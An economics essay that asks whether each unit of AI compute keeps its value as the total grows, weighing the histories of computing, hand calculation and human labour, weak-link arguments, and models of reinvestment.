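Matthew Barnett's essay for Epoch AI sets out both possibilities. In the first, AI repeats the history of phones and personal computers. Companies spend more on chips for some years, while they train new models and find new customers. Eventually nearly everyone has a good language model for routine tasks, and extra compute adds little. If engineers then get the same model to run on half the compute, AI companies mostly buy fewer chips. Barnett points out that forecasters before 2000 also had decades of data showing rising spending on computers, but the trend reversed.

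The comparison with phones is imperfect because an AI agent works without its owner's attention, so one company can run thousands at once. Sales of agents would level off only when companies ran out of work worth giving them, which could take much longer than it did for phones.

Arithmetic is a closer precedent because people were once paid to do it. Before electronic machines, "computer" was a job title for people who did calculations by hand. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, Shulman, an independent researcher, observes that the world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as they did, but that this arithmetic does not earn billions of times their wages. Extra calculations were worth less and less because the other things people needed did not grow with them.

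In Nordhaus's data, the median computer of 2000–2006 cost about 41 cents an hour. At the rate his 1850 clerk was paid per calculation, an hour of its work would have cost about $1.4 trillion, and ten hours would have cost about as much as the American economy produced in a year.

The clerk's wage capped the price of machine arithmetic, but nothing kept the price near that cap, because any manufacturer could build another machine. Similarly, a programmer's pay caps the price of having a language model fix a routine bug, and rival companies with equally good models push that price down towards the cost of running those models.

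### AI as labour

In Barnett's second possibility, AI companies build agents that can replace workers across many industries. He argues that automating all remote work would more than double GDP. AI that could do every job, including physical ones, would give businesses a reason to spend as much on compute as they now spend on wages. Wages and other compensation make up about 60 per cent of American GDP, and computing hardware made up 0.6 per cent when he wrote, so spending on compute could rise a hundredfold even without economic growth.

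A hundredfold rise in spending does not guarantee that a unit of compute keeps its value. If compute tripled every year for ten years, it would grow 59,000-fold. If spending grew only a hundredfold in that time, spending per unit would fall to about 1/590 of its starting level. Without economic growth, and with compute tripling every year, spending per unit would stay level only if the hundredfold rise took little more than four years.

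Shulman gives a reason why a unit of compute might keep its value. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, he says that once an AI can substitute for a person, twice as many computers can run two copies that do two different jobs. He accepts that some uses, such as weather forecasting, have steeply diminishing returns, but says his argument rests on copying workers. Twice as many workers generally produce about twice as much once they have enough buildings and equipment. Japan, for example, has many times more people than Singapore and a much larger economy.

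Shulman estimates that each doubling of compute has historically raised the computer industry's revenue by about one-fifth of a doubling. He expects this to rise to one doubling or more as AI learns to do most jobs. On a demand curve with constant elasticity ε, revenue is proportional to Q^(1−1/ε), where Q is the quantity of compute, so one-fifth corresponds to an ε of 1.25, close to the estimates for American computing before 2000. In the year to mid-2026, Anthropic's revenue doubled one and a half to two times for each doubling of its compute. Some of that growth came from customers of rival companies and some from a chip shortage, so it does not show that the whole industry has reached the ratio Shulman expects.

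Shulman also says past computing added so little to the economy because, for decades, a computer had only about as much processing power as an ant's brain. He says a chip like the H100 has only recently matched a human brain. This comparison is very uncertain. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, puts the brain at around 10¹⁸ computations a second, about a thousand times the peak speed of an H100. Neither figure measures the quality of the software, which Shulman agrees will determine how much a chip can do.

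Dwarkesh Patel writes that if an H100 could do the work of a human software engineer, it should rent for over $250,000 a year, which was 15 times the short-notice price at the time. That is about $28.50 an hour, or ten times the average of $2.74 that customers paid in October 2026. The figure could be too low, because a chip running day and night works more than four times as many hours as an engineer.

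Patel considers the objection that ten million extra engineers would make each one less valuable. He replies that the same argument about people is the "lump of labour" fallacy, the mistaken belief that an economy has a fixed amount of work to share out. Economists generally think skilled immigration does not lower wages in the long run, because people specialise and come up with new ideas. Patel concedes that AI workers might arrive too fast for this to hold.

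### What a tenfold increase does to the value of a unit

The two views give very different values for a unit of compute after the amount grows tenfold. If demand in the computing market has a constant elasticity of ε = 1.2, the value of the last unit is proportional to Q^(−1/1.2), so ten times as much compute cuts it to 10^(−0.83), or about 0.15 of its old level.

For labour, economists often write output as

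Y = C^0.4 · L^0.6

where L is the amount of work done, by people or by AI, and C is all other capital, such as buildings and machines. Workers then receive 60 per cent of output however many there are. If L grows tenfold and C stays the same, output rises by a factor of 10^0.6, or about four. Ten times as many workers share four times the income, so each earns 0.40 of what they earned before.

| Assumption, for ten times as much compute | Value of one unit | Earnings of all units |
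|---|---|---|
| Computing market, ε = 1.2 | 0.15 | 1.5 |
| Labour, other capital fixed | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Labour, other capital grows too, but land (10% of income) is fixed | 0.72 | 7.2 |
| Labour, every other input also grows tenfold | 1 | 10 |

The last two rows show why Shulman and Patel expect a unit to keep its value. When labour becomes abundant, each machine and building produces more, so investors build more of them, which gradually raises the value of labour again. Suppose a fifth of output goes into investment and capital starts at two and a half times yearly output, as Jones and Tonetti (2026) assume in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If labour grew tenfold overnight, the value of a unit would drop to 0.40 of its starting value, then recover to about 0.66 after ten years and 0.80 after twenty. If compute kept growing quickly, capital might never catch up.

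The labour rows assume that AI can replace any worker at any job, and that it already does nearly all the work before the tenfold increase, which is far from true today. If each of the 15 million H100 equivalents that Epoch AI counted in early 2026 could do one person's job around the clock, together they would equal about 63 million full-time workers, less than 2 per cent of the world's workforce. Ten times as many would lower the value of a unit only to about 0.94 of what it was before the increase, even if other capital stayed fixed.

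However, 63 million AI workers would already outnumber the world's few tens of millions of professional programmers. If AI could do only programming, all the extra supply would go into that one occupation and could steeply cut the value of a unit of compute. In the early years, the range of jobs AI can do matters more than the number of AI workers, because the value of workers who can switch jobs when one fills up is much harder to drive down.

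### Prices, immigrants and a bet on metals

A reader replying to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site objected that he had confused value with price. An H100 that does an engineer's job may produce $250,000 of work a year, but its rent depends on who keeps the gain. Chip owners can charge close to what the work is worth only while chips are scarce.

The two curves give very different estimates of how long high rents could last. Suppose AI could do an engineer's work and H100s rented for 15 times what they did when Patel wrote. On the computing-market curve, 26 times as much compute would bring the rent back to its earlier level, which would take about three years if compute kept tripling every year. On the labour curve with other capital fixed, it would take 870 times as much compute, or about six years.

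Patel expects the tripling to end because AI will run out of production capacity to take from phones and other devices. He expects AI's share of one leading manufacturing process to rise from 60 to 86 per cent by the end of 2027, leaving little more to take. Better chips and new factories alone would give about 1.7-fold growth a year. At that rate, the computing-market curve implies that rents would take six years to fall back, and the labour curve implies thirteen.

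Several readers also attacked the comparison with immigrants. One wrote that immigrants create work for others by spending their wages, while AI workers buy nothing. This objection is weak, because whoever receives the money that AI earns will spend or invest it, though perhaps on different things. A stronger objection is that companies can copy an AI worker immediately and at little cost, while immigrants arrive slowly enough for businesses to adjust. Even the sudden arrival of Cuban refugees in Miami in 1980, a famous test case, added only about 7 per cent to the city's workforce, and nobody has studied a tenfold increase because none has happened.

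Patel recognises that his forecast of expensive compute resembles one that the biologist Paul Ehrlich got wrong. In 1980 Ehrlich bet the economist Julian Simon that five metals would become more expensive over the next ten years. The metals became cheaper, because high prices encouraged people to find more metal and to use less of it. Patel answers that chip production responds to demand much more slowly than mining does, that buyers have fewer substitutes for chips than for metals, and that Ehrlich would have won the bet in some other decades.

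Slow supply is a good reason to expect high prices for a few years. But the history of computing is a bigger problem for Patel's argument than the history of metals. Metal prices have risen in some decades and fallen in others, while the price of an operation has fallen in every decade since the 1940s. Buyers can also use better methods instead of more chips, and these methods have been cutting the operations needed for a given result about threefold a year.

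This affects Patel's prediction that rising rents will price out uses such as AI-generated short videos. A reader replied that the compute needed for a fixed quality of output falls faster than rents will rise, so existing uses will get cheaper. Either could be right, depending on how fast rents rise. If rents rose 15-fold in two years while better methods cut the compute needed ninefold, a video would cost 1.7 times as much. If the same rise took three years, the compute needed would fall 27-fold and the video would cost about half as much.

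Patel limits his forecast to the current period. He expects compute to become cheap again once robots can turn sand and copper into computers. He and the people who cite the history of computing therefore disagree mainly about timing.

### Weak links

Some work includes steps that no amount of compute can speed up. One of Patel's readers gives the example of drug development, where AI may shorten design to the time a computer needs, but somebody still has to give the drug to patients and wait. If design takes two years and trials take eight, instant design would save a fifth of the total time, and more compute would save nothing further.

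The economist Charles Jones calls such steps weak links, because the whole process can be no better than its worst part. He argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers can invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes him as saying that a desk computer now has about 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, "but you and I are not 100 million times more productive".

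Jones and Tonetti put this into a formula. Suppose AI becomes infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of all costs, and nothing else changes. Output then grows by a factor of

(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which must be below 1 for the formula to hold. Software is about 2 per cent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by 2 per cent if σ is 0.5, and by less than 1 per cent if σ is 0.3, the value they prefer. If AI did all the thinking work, about a third of GDP, output would rise by 50 per cent or 19 per cent.

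Weak links lower the value of compute more than the computing-market curve does. In the same model with σ = 0.5, suppose AI already does all thinking work, which makes up a third of GDP, and the quantity of AI work grows tenfold. Output rises by 43 per cent, but the value of each unit of AI work falls to 2 per cent of its old level, and total income from AI work falls to a fifth. The rest of the income goes to the people and equipment that do the remaining tasks. In his slides, Jones contrasts radiologists, whose number and pay have risen although AI can read scans, with Uber drivers, whose whole job AI could take over.

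The evidence for this pessimistic result comes partly from computers themselves. According to Jones and Tonetti, computers' share of American business income rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 per cent while the amount of computing grew enormously. They write that this is exactly what an elasticity (σ) below 1 would predict. But the fall is much smaller than their preferred σ of 0.3 would predict. Coyle and Hampton's estimates imply that the price of computation fell at least a hundredfold after 2000, which would have cut computers' share of income to below 0.2 per cent if σ were 0.3. A share of 3.0 per cent implies that σ is about 0.9, much the same as the value from computing's share of GDP.

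Like that value, it is probably too high, and it measures how readily buyers substitute computing for everything else, which may differ from how readily one task substitutes for another. But if thinking work became infinitely productive, the formula gives a 38-fold rise in output with σ at 0.9, compared with a 19 per cent rise with σ at 0.3. Jones and Tonetti take 0.3 mainly from studies of how businesses substitute machines for workers, and some of the studies they cite find values up to 0.7.

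Weak links do not rule out rapid growth in their model either. If AI advances as past automation did, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. But if machines everywhere improve as fast as those in the computer industry, growth approaches 10 per cent by 2040 and becomes explosive before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The researchers describe the paper as preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks had been automated in each period, which they call a "heroic measurement".

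Coey's *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously each side takes weak links. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) predicts growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040, because its author thinks automation will come earlier than Jones does. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu's *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) accepts that rules or customers' preferences could keep much work in human hands, but considers this a fairly weak objection to explosive growth because output would still grow enormously first. Jones and Tonetti's formula supports them. If AI were infinitely productive at 95 per cent of tasks, output would be 3.6 times as high with σ at 0.3 and 20 times as high with σ at 0.5.

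Nordhaus used data to study the same question before language models existed. He showed that if information and other inputs are close enough substitutes, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, growth accelerates without limit, which is known as the economic singularity. If the elasticity is below 1, better computers eventually stop affecting growth.

He then looked for signs of acceleration in American data up to about 2015. Productivity growth had slowed, capital had not grown faster than output, and he found no hidden surge of productivity outside the computer industry. Estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour were too close to 1 to be conclusive. Two tests were weakly positive: capital's share of income was rising, and information made up a growing share of capital. Extending those two trends, he estimated that growth would not reach 20 per cent a year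 for about a century.

Nordhaus's tests can detect an acceleration that has begun, but they could not have detected AI that replaces workers, because no such AI existed in the period he studied. They are better evidence about ordinary computing, where they agree with the spending figures. He found that computing equipment may have had an elasticity below 1 since 2000, and that computers made up a declining share of capital.

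### How the slope affects reinvestment

Forecasts of very fast growth often assume that AI companies spend their earnings on more compute, which earns more, which pays for still more. Whether this works depends on how quickly the value of a unit falls. Suppose a stock of compute K earns an amount proportional to K^β, and its owners spend all of it on more compute at a fixed price. Then

dK/dt = c·K^β

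where c is a constant that depends on the price of chips. If β is 1, each unit earns the same however many there are, and the stock grows exponentially. If β is below 1, the solution is

K(t) = [K₀^(1−β) + (1−β)·c·t]^(1/(1−β))

where K₀ is the stock at the start. After a long time the stock grows only as t^(1/(1−β)), a power of time, and its growth rate keeps falling towards zero.

The computing-market curve gives β = 1 − 1/ε. With ε = 1.2, β is one-sixth and the stock eventually grows as t^1.2, only slightly faster than linearly. With the labour curve and fixed capital, β is 0.6 and the stock eventually grows as t^2.5. The table shows how long the stock takes to grow if reinvestment starts at a rate that would double it in the first year without compounding.

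| Curve | β | Time to grow tenfold | Hundredfold | Thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing market, ε = 1.2 | 1/6 | 7 years | 55 years | 380 years |
| Labour, other capital fixed | 0.6 | 3.8 years | 13 years | 37 years |
| Labour, every other input keeps pace | 1 | 2.3 years | 4.6 years | 6.9 years |

The curves differ by a factor of three for the first tenfold increase and by a factor of over 50 for the thousandfold increase, so early growth is weak evidence of which curve applies.

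The table doesn't account for wear. If a fifth of the stock wears out each year, some earnings must go to replacing it, and growth eventually stops if β is below 1. The stock would stop growing at about seven times its starting size on the computing-market curve, and at about 56 times on the labour curve with fixed capital.

Falling chip prices change the result more than wear does. If the price of compute falls at a steady rate g, a dollar of earnings buys e^(gt) times as much after t years, and

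dK/dt = c·e^(gt)·K^β

Even with β below 1, the stock now grows exponentially in the long run, at a rate of g/(1−β). Epoch AI found that performance per dollar of AI chips rose 49 per cent a year. At that pace, compute would grow about 1.6-fold a year on the computing-market curve, and total earnings about 8 per cent. On the labour curve with fixed capital, compute would grow about 2.7-fold a year and total earnings about 82 per cent. On both curves, the earnings of each unit would fall by a third a year, as fast as the price of chip performance.

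The value of a unit of computation fell over the long history of computing even as computing grew, so rapid growth in AI compute doesn't show that each unit is keeping its value. Reinvested revenue hasn't paid for all of the recent growth either. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic earned only 50 cents for each dollar it spent on compute, and investors covered the rest.

If β is 1 and chips keep getting cheaper, the growth rate rises without limit, which produces Nordhaus's singularity. In one of his simulations, where information capital improves by 10 per cent a year and its elasticity of substitution with labour is 1.25, growth becomes explosive after about 70 years. With faster improvement, this would happen sooner.

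AI could also affect how fast chips improve. Shulman cites research on a period when computing per dollar rose a million-fold while research effort rose 18-fold. That is nearly five doublings of performance for each doubling of research effort, so if AI could replace the researchers, each improvement in chips would add more than enough research effort to produce the next. The ratio has probably worsened since, as Shulman says, and he adds that any input AI cannot supply would eventually become the bottleneck. Chip research also needs factories and experiments, so the weak-link argument applies here too.

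### Which past cases resemble AI compute

A reference class is the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. The choice of class matters more here than the exact value of any elasticity, because different classes lead to forecasts in different directions.

| Past case | What it shares with AI compute | Where it differs | Value of a unit over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| All computing | Similar chips, falling prices, many uses | Most machines needed a person to use them | Fell almost as fast as the price |
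| Automated calculation | Machines took over work that people did for pay | One narrow task | Fell from the clerk's wage to the machine's cost |
| Human labour | Can do many kinds of work and move between them | Grows slowly, and nobody can copy a worker | Wages rose about tenfold after inflation from 1850 to 2006 |

Human labour shows that a resource can grow in quantity without losing value. The American population grew about 13-fold between 1850 and 2006, while wages rose tenfold. Wages rose because capital and knowledge grew even faster than the number of workers. AI compute, however, has recently tripled every year, and no economy has ever added factories, power stations and houses at that pace.

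All computing is the largest class and has the best data, but it averages over machines that depended on people for instructions, attention and data. If AI agents depend less on people for these, they remove one of the main reasons extra computing was worth so little. The class still fits AI compute well on the supply side, because chip prices have kept falling and chip owners compete with each other.

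The history of automated calculation is the closest match for any single AI ability. Once several companies have a model that can translate a contract or write a test for a program, the price of that work falls towards the cost of running the model. AI differs from the calculator because it keeps gaining abilities. Each new ability is worth close to a worker's pay at first, then falls in price as arithmetic did. The average value of a unit of AI compute depends on how fast new abilities arrive compared with how fast the old ones get cheaper.

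Jones and Tonetti's study of past automation supports this picture. They calculate that if machines had kept doing only the tasks they did in 1950, at least 87 per cent of the productivity growth in American business from 1950 to 2023 would not have happened. Weak links soon limited the gains from better machines at the old tasks, and most of the growth came from moving machines into new ones. The figure depends on ChatGPT's estimates of automation and on σ, and it falls to 57 per cent when σ is 0.1.

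On this view, AI compute today belongs somewhere between automated calculation and human labour. Programming brings in much of the money, so a fall in the value of AI programming would hurt earnings badly unless agents could move into other work. As AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, human labour becomes a better guide, and the slope that matters is the one for all the work AI can do. If a model's abilities stopped improving, the history of the clerk would apply to it almost unchanged.
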